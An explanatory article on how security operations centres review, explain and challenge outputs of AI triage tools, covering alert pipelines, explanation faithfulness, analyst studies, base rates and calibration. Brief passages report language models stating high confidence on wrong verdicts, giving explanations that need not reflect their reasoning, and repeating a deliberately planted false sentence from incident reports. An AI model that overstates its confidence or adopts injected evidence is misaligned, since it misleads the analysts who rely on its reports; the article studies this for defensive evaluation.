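# Explaining and challenging AI outputs in security tools

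## AI security tools, alerts and explanations

Organisations use artificial intelligence to help decide which events on their computers and networks are attacks. Some tools score each file, login or message for how suspicious it looks. Others use language models to search an organisation's records after a warning and write a report with a conclusion. A few can also act on the conclusion, for instance by blocking an account or disconnecting a machine from the network. All of these tools miss some attacks and flag some harmless activity, so someone has to be able to find out why a tool gave a particular output and overturn it when it is wrong.

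The person who reviews an AI security tool's output usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles signs of attack. SOC staff work through alerts, which are notices from a tool that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts concern harmless activity, largely because attacks make up a tiny share of events on a network (their base rate is low).

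### From log to response

In November 2021 an attacker got into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois, through a misconfigured database. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the incident from the centre's records. The attacker connected at 03:42, began downloading files to the server at 03:44, and then used it to scan at least 250 machines outside the centre. The scan set off an alert, which followed a fairly typical path.

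The alert started as log entries. A log is the record that a device or program keeps of its own activity. For example, a firewall records connections and an operating system records logins. The centre ran Zeek, an open-source network monitor, with a rule engine that compared the records with patterns its staff had defined. A single connection from the server to an outside machine would not have looked suspicious, but a server that contacts 250 machines on the same port fits the pattern of a scan.

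The SIEM (security information and event management) platform collects alerts and logs from across the network, searches them and raises alerts. Devices record the same information in different ways. One labels the sender's address "src_ip" and another labels it "sourceAddress", and their clocks run in different time zones. The SIEM has to convert these records to one format before it can link events from different machines, and SOC engineers have to keep that conversion working. They also decide which logs to collect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that manage user accounts). The SIEM has no record of what happens on the other two, so an AI tool that searches the SIEM can't find it either.

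The next step is triage, the first decision on an alert, which is whether to dismiss it or escalate it for further work. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of labour in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate the ones Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attacks that set off no alert. A verdict is the conclusion, at any of these stages, that an alert is malicious, benign or uncertain. Escalating an alert takes more of somebody's time but ensures a second look. As Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a dismissed alert may never be looked at again, and if it was a real attack, the attack continues.

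The next step is to respond to the incident. At the Illinois centre, analysts opened a ticket, confirmed that the attacker had downloaded something malicious, and blocked traffic to and from the server. They also suspended related servers and later restored an image of the compromised one for forensic work. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) can automate some of these steps by running prepared "playbooks" that quarantine a machine, block its traffic or revoke a user's credentials. The centre already had something similar, a router that automatically blocked addresses linked to certain alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate systems that people need. Authority to respond also varies, and a company that runs a SOC for paying customers may only be allowed to notify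 them and let them decide what to do.

AI can be used at almost any point on this path, whether to raise the alert, rank it in the queue, do the Tier 1 triage or trigger the response. A complaint that "the AI got it wrong" therefore needs a follow-up question about which step went wrong, because the reasons for the output and the people who can check them differ from step to step.

### Rules, detectors and agents

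The oldest tools run on rules that people write by hand. Wazuh's *Rules*, part of the documentation of an open-source SIEM, includes a complete example in Sigma, a common text format for such rules. The example searches the logs of Python applications for any of four error names, among them "ProgrammingError" and "DataError". Such errors can be a sign that someone is sending malformed commands to a database through a public website. If one of the names appears, the rule produces a medium-severity finding. The rule's author set that severity, and it is the same for every match. Another field lists known innocent causes, in this case "Application bugs".

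An analyst can read such a rule from top to bottom. Which word matched? In which log entry? What would have had to be different for the rule to stay silent? Each question has a complete answer, and an analyst who dislikes the answer can have the rule changed, typically by adding an exception for a program known to be harmless. The limitation is that the answer is shallow. It establishes that the word occurred and leaves open whether anyone was attacking. (A vendor that keeps its rules secret takes even this much away.)

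Developers build a trained detector by fitting a model to past examples of attacks or to a record of normal activity. The model then gives each new event, file or message a score or a class. One family of detectors treats system logs as sequences of events and flags departures from the sequences it has learned. Someone sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert. The model contains no text stating why a login scored 0.93. An analyst can still ask which inputs raised the score, what the score would have been if one of them had been different, and how the detector has done on similar events, but the answers are approximations from additional techniques applied to the model from outside. Tsegai and colleagues note that such systems process evidence in a fixed way and do not choose what else to retrieve, so a detector will not look further when the evidence is thin.

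A large language model (LLM) agent can choose which queries to run on logs and other tools. It reads the results, may query again, and writes a verdict with reasons. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) presents a workflow in which ready-made queries first produce an overview of the available data. The language model uses that overview to select further queries, then extracts raw evidence from the results and delivers the verdict. Other designs use more than logs. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a group of agents that can also consult identity records and information on what each machine is for, before one of them assembles a report.

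Commercial products work similarly. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves those it judges malicious open for an analyst. It attaches a written explanation to each, and a separate view shows the steps it took.

The agent's written explanation is separate from the record of its steps. The record can show which searches the agent ran, over what period, and what they returned, so an analyst can check the explanation against it sentence by sentence. The analyst can also ask the agent directly why it reached its verdict. The answer is more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the agent reached the verdict, even though the exchange feels like asking a colleague.

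Many SOCs run all of these together. A rule raises an alert, a detector's score moves it up the queue, and an agent investigates. An analyst who reads only the agent's report gets an explanation of the verdict but may still need to open the rule to learn why it raised the alert.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A verdict of malicious or benign can turn out in four ways.

| | The activity was an attack | The activity was harmless |
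|---|---|---|
| **Judged malicious** | True positive | False positive |
| **Judged harmless, or not flagged** | False negative | True negative |

Rules that are too narrow or logs with gaps produce false negatives, while overly broad rules produce false positives. Nearly all other events are true negatives, and nobody sees most of them. The table has no cell for uncertain verdicts, which are a reason to escalate.

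The table is harder to use than it looks, because the categories depend on whose verdict is being assessed and on what counts as an attack. If a detector flags a harmless file and an analyst correctly dismisses the alert, the detector has produced a false positive and the analyst a true negative on the same file. Someone who guesses passwords but never gets in has attacked a system without compromising it. Yang and colleagues separate such attack attempts from true attacks, in which the attacker succeeds in compromising a system or doing damage. Two SOCs with identical alerts could report quite different error rates if only one of them makes this distinction.

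A benign trigger is an alert whose rule matched correctly although the activity is legitimate in that organisation. The term comes from an analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). A typical example is an alert about outdated versions of Java. The rule correctly detects vulnerable versions every time, but a company that depends on old software may already know that it has hundreds of them. Calling these alerts false positives suggests that the rule is broken, when the problem is missing information about the company.

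Another interviewee described a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes data from a database, so every sale set off an alert for an attempted database attack. The alert could be called a benign trigger, because the rule matched the words it was written to match, or a false positive, because no database command was involved. Either way, the SOC cannot switch the rule off, because real attackers use the same words. Products do not always separate the two labels. Microsoft's agent files the alerts it considers harmless under "False Positive", presumably including benign triggers, so a count of that label would be a poor measure of how well the underlying rules work.

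When an analyst suspects that a tool's verdict is wrong, the next step is human challenge, which means testing the output against evidence and domain knowledge, with the power to overturn it. Microsoft's agent has a "Change classification" option with a field for the analyst's reason, which the system keeps for audit. Microsoft also tells customers to give the people who oversee the agent permissions at least equal to the agent's own. Without those permissions, a reviewer might read that a mailbox contained a phishing message but be unable to open the mailbox and test the report.

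### Plausible, faithful, verifiable

An explanation is any information on why a tool gave its output, from a list of influential inputs to a full written account with evidence. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for someone making a decision, it matters more whether the explanation lets them check the answer. In a SOC, verifiability means how easily an analyst can confirm a claim without redoing the investigation.

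An explanation can have any one of these and lack the others. Three invented cases:

- **Plausible only:** an agent dismisses a login from abroad as "consistent with business travel", having looked at no travel records and citing none.
- **Faithful only:** a detector's explanation correctly reports that an obscure numerical property of a file drove its score, which persuades nobody and does not help anyone decide whether the file is malicious.
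- **Verifiable only:** an agent attributes a mass deletion of files at midnight to a cleanup job, which sounds like an excuse, but it cites the job's schedule and logs; in fact the model had merely followed the verdict on an earlier alert.

Plausibility is the only one of the three that a reader can assess just by reading the explanation, which is probably why people so often use it as a substitute for the other two. It also encourages over-reliance, where analysts accept output they should have rejected. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as removing the supposedly decisive input and checking whether the output changes.

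An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the model's output when the highlights looked sensible and distrust it when they looked silly. But the highlights would never reflect how the model reached that output.

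Even a hand-written rule can come with an unfaithful explanation. In Wazuh's format, a rule has a title and a description for analysts to read, but only its detection block determines whether it fires. If someone edits the detection block without updating the description, every later alert will come with a plausible explanation of the old rule. With a hand-written rule, at least, the analyst can discover the mismatch by reading the detection block.

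Fok and Weld illustrate verifiability with a maze. If an AI tool answers only that there is a way through, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the tool also draws the path, the person can check the answer by tracing it, regardless of how the tool found the path. But if the drawn path runs into a wall, another path may still exist.

In security work, it is harder to check that something did not happen than that it did. An analyst can confirm with one search that a server contacted certain addresses at 04:10, but confirming that no other machine contacted them requires a search of every machine over the right period, in logs that may not cover them all. Benign verdicts rely heavily on negative claims like this, so a report that closes an alert will often be harder to check than an equally well-written one that escalates it.

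How much faithfulness matters depends on what the analyst is trying to decide. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to judging a single alert, which seems right, because a log entry that shows an attack does so however the model reached its verdict. They add that faithful explanations may help with debugging a model or predicting how well it will generalise. A SOC faces that kind of question when it considers letting a detector block accounts unattended. Suppose the detector has been catching malicious logins only because the test attacks in its training data all came from machines with "lab" in their names. An analyst could have confirmed each of its correct verdicts from the logs, but only a faithful explanation would have revealed the reliance on machine names before an attacker used a machine without "lab" in its name.

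## Why security teams need reasons as well as verdicts

A SOC deciding whether to let a detector block accounts needs to know how the detector works. An analyst handling a single alert usually needs to know why the detector raised it, and so does the customer who asks about that alert a month later.

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), a study of what SOC staff want from AI explanations, includes a short example log. In the log, someone tries to log in as "jsmith" through a company's VPN, the gateway that lets staff reach the internal network from outside. Two attempts fail and the third succeeds, all within 44 seconds and from the same outside address. Less than two minutes later, that address sends 10 and then 50 megabytes to an internal machine. If a tool marks this "malicious" without any explanation, the team still has to confirm the alert, choose a response, correct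 the tool if it was wrong, and account for the decision afterwards.

### Four uses of an explanation

To confirm an alert, an analyst needs observations that are quick to check. If the tool reports two failed logins and then a success, from an address that jsmith has never used before, the analyst can look up three log entries and phone jsmith. If the tool gives only a verdict, the analyst has to search everything the account did that day for what might have triggered it, and may give up. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs and heard that analysts may take no action on poorly described alarms because they can't tell whether an attack has happened. One incident responder had lost respect for products that did not show why they raised an alarm. Most of those products ran on rules, and only two of the 20 people who answered a separate survey used machine learning, so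 the complaint is older than the current generation of AI tools.

To choose a response, an analyst needs to know what the attacker did, in what order, and to which accounts and machines. "Malicious" could mean that someone guessed jsmith's password, in which case a new password and a forced logout may be enough. It could also mean that malware on jsmith's laptop stole the password, in which case it would steal the new one too. The response also depends on the direction of the transfers. The log lists the outside address as the sender, so the analyst should look for tools planted on the internal machine. If the data had gone the other way, the analyst would urgently need to find out what the company had lost.

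Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. One manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light", which signals that something is wrong but leaves somebody to spend time finding out what. Ten of the 18 wanted explanations in order to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them in order to understand the attack. No one mentioned confidence scores as helpful for understanding the attack. Until then, researchers had concentrated on explaining the model, which left analysts with lists of influential features when many were asking what to do next.

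Now suppose that jsmith was travelling, mistyped a password twice and then uploaded some work. The tool should be corrected, and the engineer doing so needs to know what triggered the alert. If it was the two failed logins, the remedy may be to require more failures before an alert. If it was the unfamiliar address, the tool may need access to travel records. If the explanation is unfaithful, the engineer will fix something that didn't cause the problem. Hand-written rules are not always clear either. The manager with the check engine light also described how staff puzzled by a rule look for whoever wrote it.

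The quickest way to correct a false alert is to make the tool ignore the user or address involved, but such exceptions tend to outlive their purpose. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that they accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. If an exception includes a written reason, such as "travelling until 14 May", the next engineer at least has grounds for deleting it.

Security teams have to explain their decisions to people who were not there at the time, such as customers, managers, auditors, and sometimes courts. These people need a record of the evidence, the fact about the local environment that settled the matter, and who made the decision. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which proposes a way to assess SOC reports, counts it as a defect when a report closes an alert with a phrase like "this poses no issue" without concretely describing the customer's systems or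 how the customer uses them. If AI contributed to the verdict, the record also has to identify the version of the tool used, since the vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks. Rastogi and colleagues recommend recording which model produced each explanation, when, and with what settings.

A SOC that can't justify closing an alert has an incentive to pass it on. Staff at firms that monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts raise many alarms with customers to be safe, because they fear fines or looking incompetent. However, one manager in Mink and colleagues' study wanted to be able to redact the explanations customers see, because a full one might reveal how the company's product worked.

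### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

If a tool supplies no reasons, the analyst has to work them out. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested whether professionals can do this. Twelve full-time analysts from one SOC in the German-Austrian-Swiss region each had 30 minutes to work through six real cases from that SOC. They had their usual tools and access rights, including the SIEM and an asset database, which lists what each machine is for and who owns it. For each case, they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and write down why. The researchers did not allow AI, which this SOC did not use anyway, so the results are a baseline for people working without AI and can't show what AI would have changed.

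An explanation generally counted as valid if it showed that the analyst understood what caused the alarm, or if another analyst could have used it.

| Outcome | Decisions (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict, valid explanation | 22 |
| Correct verdict, wrong or vague explanation | 35 |
| Correct verdict, no explanation | 3 |
| Wrong verdict or no answer | 12 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. The paper gives three different percentages for how well they explained themselves, all with the same 22 explanations on top. The 31% is a share of all 72 decisions, and the 37% is a share of the 60 correct ones. The 39% in the abstract is a share of "provided explanations", and it fits the 57 correct decisions that came with any explanation at all, although the paper does not spell this out. The 31% is the figure to use for how often an analyst got the case right and could also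 say why. (The paper's person-by-person results add up to 23 valid explanations instead of 22, which makes no practical difference.)

One of the six cases has to be excluded. The paper labels a flood of Windows connectivity checks a false alarm, but according to a footnote, the machine should never have sent them, which would make the alarm true. Excluding the case still leaves a gap between correct decisions and valid explanations. The analysts were right in 51 of the remaining 60 decisions but, by the person-by-person results, gave a valid explanation in 21.

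Three of the remaining five cases were harmless, so an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have been right 60% of the time without having a reason for any verdict. Harmless alerts are far more common in a real queue, where the same policy would score much higher. A good record of correct verdicts is therefore weak evidence that an analyst or a tool can recognise an attack.

In one case, eleven analysts correctly judged alarms from developers' machines to be false, but only one gave a valid reason, "developer test". The firewall had a rule that explicitly allowed this traffic. Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu", which is an operating system. That was not exactly wrong, but this SOC treats such downloads as suspicious because they can hide an attack. An analyst who thinks Ubuntu downloads are harmless will also close the next such alarm, even if it comes from a machine in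 the accounts department. A supervisor who looked only at verdicts would not have seen the difference between these two analysts.

The analysts explained their verdicts best when the alarm came from a scheduled vulnerability scan. All twelve reached the right verdict and eight gave the right reason, since a single lookup in the asset database identified the machine as a scanner. They did worse on real attacks. Nine recognised that an infected machine had tried to contact a server that attackers use to control malware, but only five could explain it. Some just repeated the alarm's name, "Suspected Botnet", or pasted in text from the SIEM. Ten were right about a malicious script that security software had quarantined, but only four explained it properly. One of the others wrote that the software had recognised the script as malicious, which is true of every alarm that software raises and so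 doesn't confirm that this one was correct.

Moosmann and colleagues single out three analysts for comparing several log fields, checking the SIEM's data against the asset database, searching for related events and writing detailed reasons. A fourth analyst gave more valid explanations than two of them, so this is better read as a description of how they worked than as a ranking. One of the weakest performers finished in 18 minutes and felt confident, but had not looked at details such as addresses and domains. One poor explanation read "action was prevented, it is OK". But a block only stops one connection, and the analyst still has to find out why the machine attempted it. Neither confidence nor long experience in IT guaranteed good explanations, though twelve people are too few to establish much about either.

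Afterwards, analysts frequently blamed "missing information", such as what a system was for, who owned an address, or which port was involved. Nearly all of this was in the logs or the asset database, but they had not found it in the five minutes or so they had for each case. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is how tools organise and present data, more than the amount of data. If so, one of the most useful things an AI explanation could do is simply show the machine's role and owner next to the alarm, though the study did not test this.

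The study is small, and scoring the answers took judgement. One of the three assessors thought "developer test" was too vague, while the assessor with inside knowledge of the SOC accepted it. The researchers also acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly, though this would leave a colleague who takes over the case at the end of a shift with much the same problem.

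### What analysts in different roles want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 (nine from Tier 1, eleven from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3). They report few of the survey answers, so their findings about roles are based on the interviews.

Tier 1 analysts wanted a short summary, a recommended next step, and any matching indicators of compromise, which are known traces of an attack such as a malicious domain. Tier 2 analysts wanted a story that linked alerts from different systems. Tier 3 analysts wanted details of the model's inner workings, including estimates of its uncertainty and a view of its behaviour over time. These preferences fit the uses above fairly well, since Tier 1 mostly confirms alerts, Tier 2 chooses a response, and Tier 3 corrects the tools by refining the detection rules. Several people with more than three years in a SOC had little use for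 basic descriptions of attacks or step-by-step instructions, but thought newcomers would value them.

Analysts also wanted explanations to take account of their own organisation. One SOC manager said that a 92% confidence score for a phishing alert would mean more with context on how the tool had arrived at it, such as the logs or past incidents it had used. Another interviewee complained that a popular product lacked "the organizational perspective". The missing information is similar to what the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study had failed to find for themselves.

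However, people may not benefit from what they ask for. Rastogi and colleagues found that participants would accept output from a less accurate tool if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. That is reasonable if they check the evidence, but otherwise they are likely to rely on the tool too much.

The paper's own example of a good narrative explanation contains two mistakes. The log it explains has three entries: a failed login as "admin", a successful switch from that account to root (the account with full control of the machine), and an outgoing connection. The explanation describes this as "brute-force access" followed by privilege escalation and possible data theft. But a brute-force attack takes many guesses, and the log contains only one failed login and no successful one. The explanation also classifies the sequence under a technique that uses the Windows command shell,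 although the command in the log, "su", belongs to Unix-like systems. A busy Tier 2 analyst could easily miss both mistakes because the explanation is the kind of story they had asked for.

The paper also proposes that trust rises with the amount of detail up to a point and then falls, but it gives little evidence for the fall. The published trust scores average about 4.8 out of 10 for low detail, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The researchers left out some of the data for lack of space, but none of the published data shows a decline. The interviews do support the simpler point that analysts skip long explanations during triage and come back to them when they investigate or write reports.

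Evidence on how analysts use language models fits these preferences. Ndichu and colleagues review a field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about understanding commands, such as what a line of code in a log would do. Another 22% were about writing and editing text. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they were looking at and did not give it high-stakes decisions. Ndichu and colleagues point out that these figures do not measure whether the investigations became more accurate.

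### When a verdict is enough

A reasonable argument against emphasizing explanations is that they don't make up for a poor error rate, and practitioners care a great deal about whether a tool is right. Ten of the 18 people in Mink and colleagues' study named correct classification as a factor in choosing tools, and one manager said that customers will immediately throw out a product if its false positives annoy them.

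Explanations also take time to read. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts per SOC per day, 62% of which staff ignore. At 30 seconds each, reading an explanation for every alert would take about 32 hours a day, or four eight-hour shifts. Some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees doubted that explanations would save enough time to make up for the time spent reading them. One had never met an analyst who acted on an alert without investigating it first. If analysts always investigate, an explanation saves time only if it shortens the investigation. Another interviewee worried that a wrong explanation would persuade someone to dismiss a real attack. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations improve decisions on balance, because interviews can't settle that question.

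A bare verdict can be enough when a SOC knows how often the tool is wrong and can tolerate the errors. For example, an email quarantine filter handles thousands of broadly similar messages, treats all the ones it catches the same way, and lets users recover them. If staff regularly check random samples of both quarantined and delivered messages, they will know both of the filter's error rates, and an explanation for every message would add very little. The SOC should still keep the evidence so that staff can explain the occasional decision that a user disputes.

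This works less well for many other tools. Teams often measure only the errors that people complain about, which leaves out attacks nobody noticed. Measurements also go out of date as attackers change their methods. The manager who made the check engine comparison expected a model to last 90 to 120 days, or perhaps six months, so an error rate from last year may be of little use. An error rate from the vendor's test network may be of little use too, because that network doesn't include businesses like the one that sells drop tables.

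Even a recent and accurate error rate doesn't help a security team choose a response. If a tool is wrong about one alert in a hundred, the team should take the jsmith alert seriously, but they still won't know whether to reset a password or disconnect a machine. An error rate is also an average, so a tool that is right about 99% of alerts overall might be wrong about every alert from the developers' machines. A developer who has just lost access to an account will want to know why the tool flagged it, and the overall accuracy doesn't explain that.

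## Reading scores, thresholds and confidence correctly

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often a tool's alerts are wrong. A detector can classify 99% of all events correctly even when 99% of its alerts are false, because attacks are so rare that false alerts on even a small share of harmless events outnumber them.

### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector flags 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alerts, plus 9,999 false alerts from the 999,900 harmless events. An analyst who opens one of these 10,098 alerts at random has slightly less than a 1% chance of finding a malicious event.

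Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any set of rates (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alert | attack) × P(attack) + P(alert | harmless) × P(harmless)]

With the numbers above, P(attack | alert) is 0.99 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or 0.0098. The analyst needs this probability, but the advertised 99% is P(alert | attack). Confusing the two ignores the base rate, so the mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

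The alert is still useful evidence, since it raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If a second detector with the same error rates flags the same event, the chance rises to about 50%, provided that the two detectors' errors are independent. Often they aren't, because the same unusual backup job can trigger false alerts from both.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, first presented in 1999, Axelsson imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. The share of real alarms here therefore depends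 far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate.

### Precision, recall and negative predictive value

| Measure | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | If the tool flags something, how likely is it to be an attack? | 99 of 10,098 alerts, or 0.98% |
| Recall (detection rate) | What share of the attacks does the tool flag? | 99 of 100 malicious events, or 99% |
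| Negative predictive value | If the tool dismisses something, how likely is it to be harmless? | 989,901 of 989,902 unflagged events, or 99.9999% |

An analyst reviewing an alert needs to know the tool's precision, while a manager worried about missed attacks needs to know its recall. Teams often estimate recall by staging their own attacks.

Negative predictive value matters when a team decides whether to leave dismissed items alone, but it is high for almost any tool when attacks are rare. If the detector in the example missed half of the malicious events, its negative predictive value would still be 99.995%. A tool that never flagged anything would score 99.99% on both negative predictive value and accuracy, and that accuracy is higher than the working detector's 99%.

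Precision and negative predictive value both depend on the base rate, so values measured in a test don't apply to a live queue with a different base rate. For example, one agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested reached a precision of 95% on a set in which 18% of the alerts came from attacks. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 8% in a queue where one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack.

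The base rate also changes between log and response. If an agent triages a detector's alerts, the agent's base rate is the detector's precision. In the example, that would be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, so the agent's task is easier than the detector's.

### Scores, severity labels and stated confidence

Security tools display several kinds of number that look like probabilities. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that uses two of them. Its sample alert, "Unfamiliar sign-in properties", has a severity of 0.75. A severity label normally indicates how serious the activity would be if it were a real attack. Someone set the 0.75 in advance, and it does not mean that the sign-in has a 75% chance of being an attack.

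The same system uses a model trained on analysts' past decisions to give each alert a priority score between 0 and 1. The score estimates whether an analyst would add the alert to an investigation. This is close to estimating whether the alert is a real attack, but if analysts habitually dismiss a type of alert that is occasionally real, the model will learn to give that type a low score. Other detectors score how far an event departs from normal activity. A higher score should mean a more suspicious event, but a score of 0.9 may correspond to very different risks in different products.

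A language model writes its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer. In one case from Tsegai and colleagues, an alert about a successful email login had a severity of 3 out of 15. An agent called it an attack with 0.95 confidence because seven logins in three minutes looked automated. The logins were harmless, and a second agent pointed out that they were consistent with a mail program reconnecting.

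*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on general questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Analysts can't correct for this by subtracting nine points, because the gap depended on difficulty. On the hardest version of a question about life expectancy, average confidence was 34%, but the true chance of being right was under 10%. On easy tests, most models were underconfident.

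The gap was much larger in a security task. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had models extract attacker groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques from reports on real incidents. The models' average confidence was above 80 out of 100, but only 5% to 32% of the items they extracted counted as correct. The scoring was strict and rejected anything outside a short list of main items, even if the report mentioned it. But more than 97% of the confidence figures fell between 80 and 100, which left little room to separate good answers from bad ones.

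Qian then added a false sentence to each of 45 reports, tying an unrelated vulnerability to the incident. The two cheaper models in the study reported the unrelated vulnerability at least 95% of the time, with about the same stated confidence as the true one. Repeating the question five times and counting how often each item came up gave a better ranking than stated confidence. However, a false sentence in the evidence can produce the same wrong answer all five times.

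Some tools instead use the probability a model assigns to the word "malicious" or "benign" in its verdict as a confidence score. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, found that this stops working if the model reasons in writing first. The model has already written a conclusion such as "the detection is malicious" before it reaches the verdict, so the final word is almost certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. They trained a second model to read the alert, reasoning and verdict and estimate the chance that the verdict was correct.

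A model's confidence in its verdict needs to be converted into the chance of an attack before it is compared with a detector's score. If the estimate is reliable, a confidence of 0.95 means a 5% chance of an attack when the verdict is "benign" and a 95% chance when it is "malicious".

### Testing calibration on past alerts

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of attacks, so that about 80% of the alerts that score 0.8 are real. A team can test this on its own past alerts by grouping them into score bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share that turned out to be attacks. Here is an invented example with 5,000 alerts:

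| Score band | Alerts | Average score | Attacks found | Share that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 4,000 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 600 | 0.35 | 12 | 2% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.65 | 25 | 10% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 150 | 0.92 | 60 | 40% |

This detector ranks alerts well, because the share of attacks rises with each higher score band, but its scores are much too high to read as probabilities. Alerts in the top band have an average score of 0.92 but only a 40% chance of being real.

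Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of alerts in each band. Here it is 0.12, which seems tolerable only because 80% of the alerts are in the bottom band, where the gap is small. The gap in the top band is 0.52, so a team should look at the bands as well as the average.

The simplest correction is to replace each score with the share of positive outcomes measured in its score band. Two common alternatives are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. All of these corrections preserve the ranking, though they can create ties.

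The outcomes have to come from people who investigated the alerts. Turcotte and colleagues excluded 728,834 alerts that their system had closed, so that the model would not learn from its own output. A calibration test needs the same exclusion, but that exclusion removes most of the low-scoring alerts, so somebody should investigate a random sample of those by hand. The sample has to be large, because if a team checks 300 closed alerts and finds no attacks, the true share of closed alerts that are attacks could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

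A team should also fit any correction on older alerts and test it on newer ones, because calibration can go out of date quickly. Khanna and colleagues used two weeks of alerts from a large SOC to choose a threshold at which 98.0% of the alerts their system would close were harmless. In the following week's alerts, that share fell to 90.8%. They recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration.

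*Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, a summary of the work by the researchers' employer, CrowdStrike, leaves out this drop. It gives the 98% target alongside results from the later week, when the system closed 64.8% of harmless alerts and a simpler model closed 21.8%, and says the improvement came "at the same high precision". But in that week, 98.3% of the alerts that the simpler model would have closed were harmless, compared with 90.8% for the new system, so part of the improvement came from accepting more mistakes.

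### When to escalate

Lowering the threshold for escalation catches more attacks but creates more work for analysts. Turcotte and colleagues could remove 34% of alerts from the queue with a false-negative rate of 1.5%, meaning the system would wrongly close 1.5% of the alerts that deserved investigation. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm missed attacks cause and how much time analysts spend on false alarms.

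Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, C_fp the cost of a needless review, and C_fn the cost of a missed attack. Escalating wastes a review if the alert is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Dismissing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Escalating is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fp is less than p × C_fn, which rearranges to:

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

If a needless review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $20,000, the threshold for escalating an alert is an attack probability of 20 ÷ 20,020, or about 0.1%. An analyst who is "80% sure it is benign" is accepting a 20% chance of an attack, which is 200 times the threshold. Even at 99% sure, the risk is ten times the threshold. In the 80% case, dismissing the alert costs $4,000 on average and escalating it costs $16. The $20,000 is bound to be a rough guess, but dismissing would be cheaper only if a missed attack cost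 less than $80.

Under the rule, even a detector with 1% precision can be worth having. Reviewing all 10,098 alerts in the earlier example would cost about $202,000 and catch 99 attacks that would have cost $1.98 million, if each malicious event was a separate attack and the reviews caught them all. Each unflagged event has a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, so the team does not need to review those. However, at ten minutes each, the alert reviews would fill 210 eight-hour shifts a day. A team without that many people has to start with the alerts where p × C_fn is highest and find ways to reduce the false positives. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem, in which acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

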